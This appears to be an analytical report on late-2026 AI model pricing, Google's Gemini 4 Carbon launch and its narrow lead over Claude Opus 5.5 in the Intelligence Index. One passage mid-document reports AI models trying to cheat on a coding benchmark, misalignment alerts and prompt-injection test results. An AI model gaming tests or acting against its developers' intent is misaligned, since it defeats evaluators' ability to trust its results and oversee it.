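The July percentages imply that GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2.50/$15 at launch and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1/$6. In under four months, the price of OpenAI's mid-tier model therefore fell by 60% for input and 67% for output, and Luna's price fell by at least 90%.

The September reductions came on top of the summer's. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* says that OpenAI measured the September cuts against its "promotional pricing" for GPT-5.6, so they would be even larger against the original prices. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the new rates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent, so the word "promotional" need not mean that prices will go up again.

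The 29 September price cut was easy to overlook because the headline price stayed at $2/$10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10 per million tokens, half the rate for GPT-6 Sol a week earlier. This would have made an agent that rereads the same material dozens of times noticeably cheaper to run.

Astra was the exception, with its price still at September's $10/$50 when Terra came out. OpenAI had cut GPT-5.6 Luna's price after three weeks, so it could have cut Astra's during the seven and a half weeks Astra had been on the market.

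### Why prices fell

OpenAI attributes the lower price to its models becoming cheaper to run. In July it said that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a process led by people, had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. It said Sol had also designed and run hundreds of experiments that raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

Even if these gains were entirely separate, together they would lower costs by only about 30%. That is enough to explain the 20% cut to GPT-5.6 Terra but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI also mentioned improvements without giving figures, such as better distribution of work across its hardware, so its costs may have fallen further. But they are unlikely to have fallen by 80% in the three weeks after launch. Luna's first price was probably well above what the model cost to run, or OpenAI accepted a much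 smaller margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch.

In September OpenAI again credited efficiency, this time mainly better caching. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, reported that the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing had fallen by more than half across billions of requests. Better caching could roughly halve the cost of handling input, but it does much less for output, which a model has to generate anew each time. Output prices nevertheless fell by at least as much as input prices. GPT-6.1 Terra's price may also be lower because the model is smaller or simpler to run than its predecessor, which customers cannot check.

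Lower costs allow a company to cut prices but don't force it to. Axios also reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra money. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a business can run the model on its own or rented machines without paying the developer per token. 第一财经 likewise attributes OpenAI's more aggressive pricing since 2025 to open models, and cites as an early example a cut of up to 80% in the output price of o3, a reasoning model.

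The prices that Chinese developers charge on their own services, which Franzen listed on 22 September, fit this explanation well. For the job with 1 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, they work out as follows:

| Model | List price | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2/$12 | $4.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2/$6 | $3.20 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40/$4.40 | $2.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak hours | $1.32/$3.96 | $2.11 |
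| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **$1/$5** | **$2.00** |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66/$1.98 | $1.06 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435/$0.87 | $0.61 |

The old Terra cost more than all of these Chinese models, while the new one costs less than several of them. The comparison assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is rarely true, and it ignores differences in quality. Still, a customer considering GLM-5.3 only to save money would have had less reason to leave OpenAI after 26 October.

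OpenAI also wanted customers to use its models more. In July it said the lower prices would make high-volume work, such as classifying customer messages or analyzing large sets of documents, affordable on a much greater scale, and it made a similar argument for Terra. 第一财经 interprets the October cut as an attempt to win frequent, routine business tasks, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped Terra would start an era of computer use. It links this attempt to OpenAI's need for money. OpenAI reportedly expected to use up as much as $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, and Altman had ruled out a share offering in 2026.

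At the new prices, customers would have to run 2.2 times as many jobs like the one above for OpenAI to earn the same revenue, and each job would still have to sell for more than it cost to run. Computer use is a sensible place to try lower prices because companies have a lot of routine screen work that they would not have automated at the old price.

Astra's unchanged price suggests that OpenAI cut Terra's price at least as much to compete and gain volume as to pass on lower costs. Better caching and faster code should make a large model cheaper to run too, so if OpenAI were only passing on savings, it should have cut Astra's price as well. Instead, it cut prices where customers had cheap alternatives and a lot of routine work, and held the price for the hardest jobs, where customers have fewer alternatives. OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep Astra expensive, such as a shortage of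 computing power to run it.

### The same day as Anthropic's filing

Anthropic published its S-1, which gave investors their first look at its accounts, on the same day that OpenAI, its largest competitor, released the half-price Terra. 第一财经 opens its report with this coincidence but attributes the price to open models, volume and OpenAI's need for cash.

The filing doesn't explain the price well. OpenAI had been cutting prices for three months and had already halved Sol's and Luna's. Terra was the only tier still without a GPT-6 model. A price of about $1/$5 would have been a reasonable guess a month earlier, because it falls between the prices of Luna and Sol.

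The filing could have influenced the date, since OpenAI may have held back a finished model until a convenient moment, as it may have done with Sol and Luna in September. OpenAI certainly saw Anthropic as a competitor, since it compared Terra with Claude Opus 5.5 and claimed that Terra cost about a ninth as much per task on Agents' Last Exam. But it would have had the same reason to do so on any other day. No public statement or report from people inside OpenAI connects the launch with the filing.

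### Whether OpenAI expected Carbon

The case that OpenAI had Carbon in mind is even weaker. Google had promised more Gemini 4 models but had not given a date. OpenAI could have learned the date privately, for example from an early tester, but there is no evidence that it did.

Terra would also have been an odd way to get ahead of Carbon, which had a list price four times as high. If OpenAI had expected a strong new model at $4/$20, it would more naturally have cut the price of Astra or released a better model near the top of its range. But it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and may not have had a better model ready, so the fact that it did neither doesn't prove that it was unaware of Carbon.

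Google's closest competitor to Terra was Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose introductory price was due to double to $1.50/$7.50 on 1 January 2027, according to Franzen's table. Terra cost a third more than Flash in October and would cost a third less from January. If OpenAI had a Google model in mind when it set Terra's price, it was much more likely to be Flash than Carbon.

EconoTimes and 최 compare Terra with other OpenAI models in their accounts of the launch and don't mention any Gemini model. OpenAI also had Terra's prices, test results and safety report ready on 26 October, which suggests that it planned the release rather than rushing it out on news of a rival. It could still have moved the release forward by a day or two without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

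## Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 28 October 2026, two days after OpenAI released its half-price Terra. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model, with particular skill in cybersecurity and "long horizon" work, meaning jobs that take an agent hours or days. Almost nobody outside Google could use it yet. About three hours after the announcement, Google's parent company, Alphabet, published its third-quarter results.

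### What Google said about the model

Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) reports that Google's own teams had seen Carbon work for days on one engineering task, such as tracing a subtle bug through a large codebase and fixing it. Google also claimed improvements in scientific tasks, web development and the handling of images and other media, according to HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026). Carbon accepts text, images, speech and video but returns only text. It can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, according to Artificial Analysis figures in TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026).

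The claim about web development has some outside support. Carbon gained 89 points on WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for websites built by AI, and reached fourth place with a score of 1769. Google probably measured the gain against Argon. If so, the usual formula for Elo ratings, which the leaderboard uses, implies that Carbon's website would beat Argon's in about 63% of direct comparisons.

Google published a table comparing Carbon with competitors, in which Carbon trailed on two tests. GPT-6 Astra led on FrontierSWE 2, a software engineering test, with 65.5% to Carbon's 61.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.2% on OSWorld, which measures how well a model operates a computer. Including these results makes the table more believable, although Google still chose which tests to show.

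Google also made several claims about Carbon's reliability. In its internal tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that when evidence is missing, Carbon adds caveats or lists what it still needs "rather than fabricating". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the questions and never succeeded. Google had reported that Argon attempted shortcuts on 2% of coding tests, though these may not have been the same tests.

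In Google's internal coding environments, serious misalignment alerts, which flag a model acting in ways its developers did not intend, fell by almost 80% compared with Argon. How many alerts remain depends on how many Argon had set off.

None of the attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection test succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that companies running their own agents still need other protection. The warning is sensible because a benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, and real attackers can invent new ones.

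### The cybersecurity results

Defending software involves finding a flaw, checking whether an attacker could really use it, and repairing it. Google reported a result for each step:

| Test | What it measures | Carbon's score |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding real vulnerabilities | 88.2% |
| ExploitGym | Checking whether a flaw can be exploited | 54.8% |
| CWE-bench | Patching vulnerabilities | 71.0% |

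Google said that Carbon was well ahead of other models on all three tests, and Deutscher adds that it easily beat the previous record on SEC-bench Pro. The tests came from outside Google, but Google ran them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, therefore treats the lead as Google's claim.

The three scores come from separate tests, so multiplying them would not give the share of flaws that Carbon could find, confirm and fix in practice. Carbon also failed almost half the time on ExploitGym. A security team using it would probably still need people to decide which flaws were dangerous enough to fix first.

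Google ran all three tests without guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but ordinary customers would eventually buy a model that refuses some of the same work, so the scores better reflect the version for approved security teams. Cornelißen points out that nobody outside Google's access program could check these claims at the time.

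Google's internal comparisons are harder to interpret. Carbon was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code. The Chrome team found it more than ten times better than "another lab's large frontier model" at writing high-quality patches, but Google did not name the lab. The other model's success rate may also have been low. If it had produced a good patch 3% of the time, for example, Carbon would have needed a success rate of only a little over 30%.

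### Who could use Carbon

In the week of 28 October, Google began giving Carbon to "a subset of cyber defenders". It planned to extend access gradually to trusted partners through the Fairwind Program, which it had also used for early access to Argon. Developers, businesses and consumers would get the model "as soon as possible", but Google gave no date. They got it on 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release.

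Fairwind was less than two months old. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had described it on 2 September as a limited access program that let governments and trusted partners use Google's cyber defense tools. By late October it had more than 650 partners, according to Cornelißen. It was open to national cybersecurity agencies, large technology platforms, and operators of critical infrastructure such as health care, energy and banking.

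Applicants fill in a form and go through a background check. Only a partner's internal security teams may use the model. They must use a phishing-resistant login, agree to have their use logged, and not share their access. In return, partners who use the model directly through Google can ask the company to retain none of their data. These conditions ruled out most companies, however much they were willing to pay.

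Google said it was starting slowly out of caution and wanted to keep adjusting its safeguards before a wider release. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, as it had with Argon.

Little is known about how that process affected Carbon's dates. Because the process is voluntary, Google could presumably have released the model without it. Neither Cornelißen nor TrustList reports how long the testing lasts, what the government looks for or whether Google waits for an answer.

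The identical thirteen-day waits for Argon and Carbon are only weak evidence of what caused them. If the government had tested each model until it was satisfied, the waits would probably have differed. A fixed-length review would fit the dates, but so would a timetable that Google set for its own reasons.

Cornelißen sees a wider pattern of large AI companies now giving their strongest models to defenders first. Anthropic had done so with Mythos. OpenAI did not follow this pattern with Terra, which it released to ordinary customers two days before Google announced Carbon, but Terra was a mid-tier model.

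### The introductory price

Carbon had the same introductory price as Argon, $2/$10. Google put the later price of $4/$20 in a footnote and did not say when it would start. Argon's discount was due to end on 30 November, and Carbon's eventually ended on the same day.

Ordinary customers therefore got Carbon at half price for only three weeks, compared with seven for Argon. The price was of little use to them on 28 October, because they could not yet buy the model and did not know whether the discount would still apply when they could. Cornelißen advised development teams to plan with the model they could already use, which in Google's range meant Argon.

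### Two weeks or four weeks after Argon

News reports commonly say Carbon came two weeks after Argon. This is correct if counted from when paying customers got Argon, 15 days earlier, as Constantin does. Deutscher writes that Google had introduced Argon two weeks earlier, but Google had announced it four weeks earlier.

| | Argon | Carbon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Wednesday 30 September | Wednesday 28 October | 28 days |
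| General release | Tuesday 13 October | Tuesday 10 November | 28 days |

The two-week figure runs from one model's general release to the next model's announcement, which makes Google look about twice as fast as it was. Four weeks between two large models was still very quick by Google's recent standards.

### Alphabet's results the same afternoon

The US stock market closes at 4 p.m. Eastern time. Li (2026), in *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion*, had the results online at 4:04 p.m. Investors had therefore had three hours of normal trading in which to react to Carbon before they saw Alphabet's figures. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the main ones:

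| July to September 2026 | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.58 billion | up 25% |
| Google Search and other revenue | $63.35 billion | up 12% |
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.71 billion | up 103% |
| Operating income | $40.58 billion | up 30% |
| Google Cloud operating income | $11.12 billion | up 210% |
| Net income | $26.47 billion | down 24% |

In the quarter that ended on 30 September, Google Cloud more than doubled its revenue and tripled its operating profit from a year earlier. Its operating margin rose from about 24% to about 36%. Gemini 4 could not have contributed to these results, because Google announced Argon on the last day of the quarter. The late release of Google's flagship models had evidently not stopped businesses from buying its AI services.

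Alphabet's net income fell because it recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on shares it owned in other companies, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. That swing of more than $19 billion outweighed the growth in operating income. Alphabet said the latest loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

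Alphabet's shares then fell by about 10% in after-hours trading. מנדזיצקי (2026), in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*, attributes the fall to a loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, negative cash flow, and lower earnings from AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. The lower AI Mode earnings probably matter most in the long run, because search still brought in about half of Alphabet's revenue.

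Two other figures may have worried investors, though any link to the share price is only a guess. Clicks on Google's ads grew by 8% in the quarter, slower than the 11% growth over the first nine months of the year. Alphabet also listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) takes both figures from the company's filing.

None of the reported reasons for the fall involves Carbon. Investors had known about the model for three hours and were reacting to new financial figures, so the fall doesn't show that they were unimpressed by it. It suggests that cash flow and search revenue mattered more to them that evening than a new flagship model.

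Pichai told investors that AI was increasing use of Google's search engine, with queries growing at their fastest rate in five years, and that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Xinhua's account of the results includes no remark by Pichai about Carbon. A remark presenting the model as part of the quarter's good news would support the idea that Google timed the launch for the results.

### The evidence on why Google chose the date

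Google has commented on how quickly Carbon followed Argon, but no one at the company is known to have said publicly why it chose 28 October. "Carbon illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward," Kavukcuoglu wrote. HelenTech reports that Google attributed that pace to its researchers and models working together on improvements.

On about 9 October, nearly three weeks before the announcement, Business Insider reported that Google employees were already using a model called Carbon on Jetski, the company's internal coding platform. The report, by Hugh Langley, drew partly on internal documents and screenshots, according to 爱范儿's *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026). One employee told Business Insider that Carbon felt like Opus 5.5 for coding but needed more testing. Google declined to comment, according to 杨's *编程体验接近Opus 5.5* (2026).

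Google therefore did not develop Carbon in response to Terra or Anthropic's filing, both of which came more than two weeks later. The report does not make clear how finished the model was, because Google's internal names did not always match its public ones. For example, the model it sold as Argon had been called Barium-B internally. The Carbon that employees tried in early October may have been an earlier version of the one Google announced, or a different model.

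杨 also raises the possibility that Carbon was an updated version from Argon's own training, which would help to explain the short interval and the identical price. Google would still have had a reason to hold Carbon back until mid-October, since announcing a better model before customers could use Argon would have made Argon's release look pointless. This leaves about two weeks in which Carbon could have been ready and Google free to announce it.

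The intervals suggest a timetable within that period. Google announced its two large models on Wednesdays exactly four weeks apart, and released them on Tuesdays exactly four weeks apart. A company reacting to its rivals from day to day would be unlikely to produce such even gaps. But two models give only one interval, and Google did not keep to four weeks afterwards. It released Hydrogen two days after Carbon's general release and Neon six days after that.

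Safety testing could explain why most customers had to wait, but it does little to explain the date of the announcement. Google did not need to announce a model before giving it to security teams. Cornelißen notes that the security company Wiz used Argon to find flaws in the programming language PHP on 19 August, six weeks before Google announced Argon. Google could have supplied Carbon to security teams just as quietly in late October and announced it in November. It may have needed to finish some tests before publishing results, but there is no evidence that any test ended just before 28 October.

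Terra is a poor explanation for the date. Google would have had two days to respond, long enough to bring forward a prepared announcement, but it did not announce a comparable offer. Carbon cost more than Terra and was available only to security teams that had passed a background check, so a business that wanted cheap automation that week could buy Terra but not Carbon. Terra's main selling point was computer use, one of the two areas in which Google's own table showed a rival ahead. Deutscher compares Carbon with Astra, not Terra, when describing its lead over OpenAI.

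Google could still have wanted some of the attention OpenAI was getting, regardless of Carbon's price and availability. But it would have had the same motive after any rival's launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been launching models almost every week.

The only evidence linking Carbon's launch to Anthropic's filing is the timing. Carbon outscored Anthropic's best-ranked model by one point, 59 to 58, in the Intelligence Index as investors were first seeing Anthropic's accounts, which could have made the company seem easier to catch. But Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would have been reducing the value of its own stake. Cornelißen and TrustList both describe Carbon's announcement without mentioning the filing or Terra.

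Alphabet's results are a more plausible influence, because Google could plan around them. Large listed companies normally publish the date of their results weeks in advance, while Google probably could not have known when OpenAI would release Terra. Alphabet's executives would also have known for some time that net income had fallen, and a new leading model would give them better news to discuss. If Google had picked a working day at random between 14 and 30 October, its chance of choosing results day would have been one in thirteen.

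That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a product launch, a share filing, a new ranking and the results all fell between Monday and Wednesday, and almost any date that week would have been close to at least one of them. Google had also announced and released Argon on days without results. If Google hoped Carbon would help its share price, it got little visible benefit, although nobody can tell how far the shares would have fallen without the announcement.

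The new Intelligence Index is the other event that Google may have known about beforehand. Artificial Analysis published version 5 on 27 October, and Google quoted Carbon's first place in it when announcing the model the next day. Artificial Analysis had early access to Carbon, so the two companies were in contact. Google may have waited for a ranking in which it expected to do well, or it may already have settled on the date and used the newest score available. Deutscher's date for the new version, 28 October, is a day late; a same-day release would have made joint planning look more likely.

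The file names of the artwork in Google's announcement include the number 102726, which looks like 27 October 2026 in American date order. It could be the day the designers finished the images, or the day Google originally meant to publish. A planned date of 27 October would coincide with the new Index and weaken the case that Google timed the launch to the results, since it would have been aiming for the day before them. If it is instead the day the designers finished, Google was completing its material a day after Terra came out, which would be consistent with a late decision.

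## How Carbon passed Claude Opus 5.5 in the Intelligence Index

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index with 58 points when Artificial Analysis published it on 27 October. Carbon entered the next day with 59. One small component, which rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know an answer, gave Carbon an advantage of almost two points. On the rest of the Index, Opus 5.5 was probably about a point ahead.

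### What version 5 measures

Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category of factual knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Weight | What a model has to do | Private | Leader on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for a business project lasting several weeks | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating of 1812) |
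| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across simulated apps | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | No | Muse Wonder (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of a real software project | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical tasks on the command line | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
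| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks on the command line | No | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Yes | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions, or decline to | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions | No | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

The two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, together make up 30% of the index. To make room, Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, which covered professional tasks, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts, and halved the weight of GDP.pdf.

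Three other tests became harder or cleaner. HLE-Diamond is a refined, 1,000-question version of an older test, Humanity's Last Exam. For CritPt, the firm kept 40 of 70 physics problems, leaving out those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. It also removed AA-Omniscience questions that it had already published or that were too easy for models.

Private tests, whose tasks or answers are hidden from outsiders, now make up 60% of the Index, up from 45% in version 4.3 and 20% in version 4.1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) began raising their share in early September, it said it wanted to make the Index harder for AI companies to game. Public questions and their answers may have been in a model's training data. However, outsiders can't fully check the results of private tests.

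Before Carbon arrived, the new version had cut Opus 5.5's lead over Astra from five points to one, so any new model slightly better than Astra could take first place.

There is little sign that the changes favored Google. Argon lost ground in the new version, and the weight for not hallucinating stayed at 5%. Argon was five points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version, so Carbon would have had to beat Argon by six points to pass Opus 5.5 there. Carbon beat Argon by nine points on the new version, but some of that lead may have come from tests that the old version didn't include.

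### Five weeks in first place

Opus 5.5 had not led for long. On 4 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first and Astra was second. When version 4.3 of the index came out later that month, Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53 and the older Claude Opus 5 at 51.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives it 58 points on version 4.3.2 of the index, the highest of 212 comparable models. Opus 5.5 was in first place by 28 September, when Sonnet 5.5 entered in second, so Opus led for at least 30 days and probably 36.

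First place had moved between companies earlier in the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took it in April, breaking a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June with a lead of almost five points over any other company's best model. By those standards, a change of leader after five weeks and by one point was unremarkable.

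On 4 September Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI. Google was first 54 days later. Argon had closed most of the gap to first place by the end of September.

### Where Carbon was ahead and where it was behind

Carbon came first in four of the nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis. It took the lead from Opus 5.5 in HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, from Astra in Terminal-Bench-Science, and from Argon in AutomationBench-AA. These four tests make up 45% of the Index. Opus 5.5 kept first place only in FrontierCode 2.0.

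More than half of that 45% comes from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public. Google could have trained on them, deliberately or not, but so could its competitors, and there is no evidence that Carbon benefited more than other models.

Carbon trailed Opus 5.5 in coding. Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index, in which each model works inside an agent program, often one made by the model's developer. Carbon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity, and Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code. On one component test, an older version of FrontierCode, Carbon scored 51% and Opus 5.5 scored 56%. Some of the difference may come from the programs rather than the models.

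Artificial Analysis described Carbon as second only to Opus 5.5 in this ranking, which was true among single models. On the same day, it tested GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which divides work between Anthropic and OpenAI models. Copilot Fusion finished two points behind Opus 5.5 and slightly ahead of Carbon, at half Opus 5.5's cost per task.

The three-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 lasted. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives them 55 and 58 on 18 November. Both models had lost about four points, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests or the grading.

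Carbon was further behind in knowledge work. AA-Briefcase rates models on the Elo scale, mostly by comparing their work directly. Carbon scored 1609, behind Grok 4.7 (1638), Muse Wonder (1659), Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678) and the leader, Sonnet 5.5 (1812). It still scored 126 points higher than Argon. Most of the improvement was in presentation, Argon's weakest area, where Carbon gained 293 points.

To include these ratings in the Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Carbon's rating becomes 55% and Sonnet 5.5's becomes 66%. The ratings make up 15% of the Index, so the difference amounts to about 1.5 points, more than Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5.

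Other AI models do much of the grading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models jointly grade AA-Briefcase, which should limit any bias towards a model's own family. A small OpenAI model is the only AI judge on four other tests, which together carry 45% of the index's weight. That could conceivably help OpenAI's models, but it gives neither Google nor Anthropic an obvious advantage over the other.

### The one-point margin

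AA-Omniscience contributes to the Index in two parts. Accuracy carries 10%. The other 5% goes to what Artificial Analysis calls the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% and Opus 5.5's was 50%:

Carbon: 5 × (1 − 0.11) = 4.45 points

Opus 5.5: 5 × (1 − 0.50) = 2.50 points

Carbon therefore gained 1.95 points on Opus 5.5 from this part alone. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the exact gain could be from 1.90 to 2.00 points.

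The overall scores are also rounded, so Carbon's lead of 59 to 58 could be anything from just above zero to almost two points. Even so, Opus 5.5 was almost certainly ahead on the 95% of the Index outside the hallucination component. With those weights scaled up to 100%, Opus 5.5 would score about 58.4 and Carbon about 57.4. The two models would tie if the hallucination component's weight were 2.5% instead of 5%.

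Carbon gave back some of its advantage on accuracy. It answered 58% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis did not give Opus 5.5's accuracy in its post on Carbon, but it can be worked out from the overall AA-Omniscience score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, Opus 5.5 must have answered about 65% correctly. Out of 100 questions, the models would do roughly as follows:

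| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

On AA-Omniscience, Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Opus's higher accuracy earned it about 0.7 points on the Index, which reduces Carbon's net gain from the benchmark to about 1.2 points.

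Published results partly explain the rest of the margin. Carbon must have scored at least as well as the previous leader on each test where it came first. On AutomationBench-AA, Opus 5.5 can't have scored more than about 71%, because Sonnet 5.5 came closest to Argon with that score.

| Part of the Index | Weight | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Effect on Carbon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinating | 5% | 89% | 50% | +1.95 |
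| Factual accuracy | 10% | 58% | about 65% | about −0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | at least 63% | 59% | at least +0.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | at least 78% | at most 71% | at least +0.35 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | at least 68% | 68% | 0 or more |
| The other five tests | 55% | | | about −1.2 or lower |
| Whole Index | 100% | 59 | 58 | +1 |

Opus 5.5 thus did better overall on the five tests that make up more than half of the Index, including both coding tests and AA-Briefcase. Carbon's lead on the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science had nothing to do with hallucination, but it would not have been enough for first place.

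The result also depends on the Index counting wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, rather than of all questions. Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 17% of all questions and Carbon on about 5%. If the Index had used those figures, Carbon's advantage on this measure would have shrunk from 1.95 points to about 0.6, and Opus 5.5 would probably have stayed first by a fraction of a point.

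One could just as reasonably argue that the Index gives hallucination too little weight, since a wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal. Swapping the weights for accuracy and for not hallucinating would have put Carbon more than three points ahead. First place therefore depended on a judgment about how much caution should count, and users will disagree about that.

Argon was already cautious, with a hallucination rate of only 4% on the same questions, yet it was eight points behind Opus 5.5 in the Index. Carbon guessed more often than Argon, which lowered its score by about a third of a point. It passed Opus 5.5 because it had caught up in most other areas while keeping much of Argon's caution.

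*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) correctly describes Carbon as "narrowly beating" Opus 5.5, but wrongly calls it the least likely model to hallucinate. Argon was less likely to. Google said that Carbon made half as many unsupported claims as Argon, which also fits poorly with Argon's lower hallucination rate. The two tests may measure different things, since Google's was internal and apparently covered cases where evidence was missing, not general knowledge.

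The hallucination rate also depends on the choice of questions. Argon's rate was 15% on the September version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on the October version, while Astra's only went from 51% to 50%. An 11-point change in the rate changes the Index score by 0.55 points, about half of Carbon's lead.

### How certain the lead was

Artificial Analysis gave no margin of error for the overall scores when it announced Carbon's lead, though it does calculate confidence intervals for the AA-Briefcase ratings. According to Artificial Analysis, CritPt has 40 physics problems and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks. A one-point lead on the Index is equivalent to solving four more of the physics problems or about five more of the research tasks.

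If the 70 research tasks were a random sample of similar work, a model scoring about 60% would have a standard error of around 6 percentage points on this test, or 0.9 points on the Index. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes part of this uncertainty, because both face the same easy and difficult ones. But Carbon might not still lead with a different set of tasks.

A model's score also varies by chance when it repeats the same tasks. Artificial Analysis reduces this variation by running five of the tests three or five times each and averaging the results. It runs the other four, which carry 45% of the index's weight, only once. A single run matters little for AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, but more for AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks.

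A change in grading can move a score by as much as Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt after the test's creators made the grading more robust. By 18 November, Carbon's score had risen from 59 to 60, presumably for that reason. Opus 5.5 was regraded too, so the change in Carbon's score does not mean that Opus 5.5 had been ahead all along.

The safest reading is that Carbon and Opus 5.5 were about equally capable overall, with different strengths. Artificial Analysis described their overall intelligence as "comparable" when discussing their costs, in the same post where it declared Carbon the new number one.

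### What the scores cost

Cost was a better basis for choosing between Carbon and Opus 5.5 than the one-point gap in their index scores. Carbon was about 23% cheaper per task at list price and 61% cheaper at its introductory price.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Tasks for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), list price | 59 | $7.76 | 129 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), introductory price | 59 | $3.88 | 258 |
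| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 | 160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 | 787 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), list price | 50 | $7.68 | 130 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | in the top ten | $0.96 | 1,042 |

Carbon's saving over Opus 5.5 came mainly from using fewer tokens, because even the price of cached input was the same. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that price in September from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as Google's list price for Carbon.

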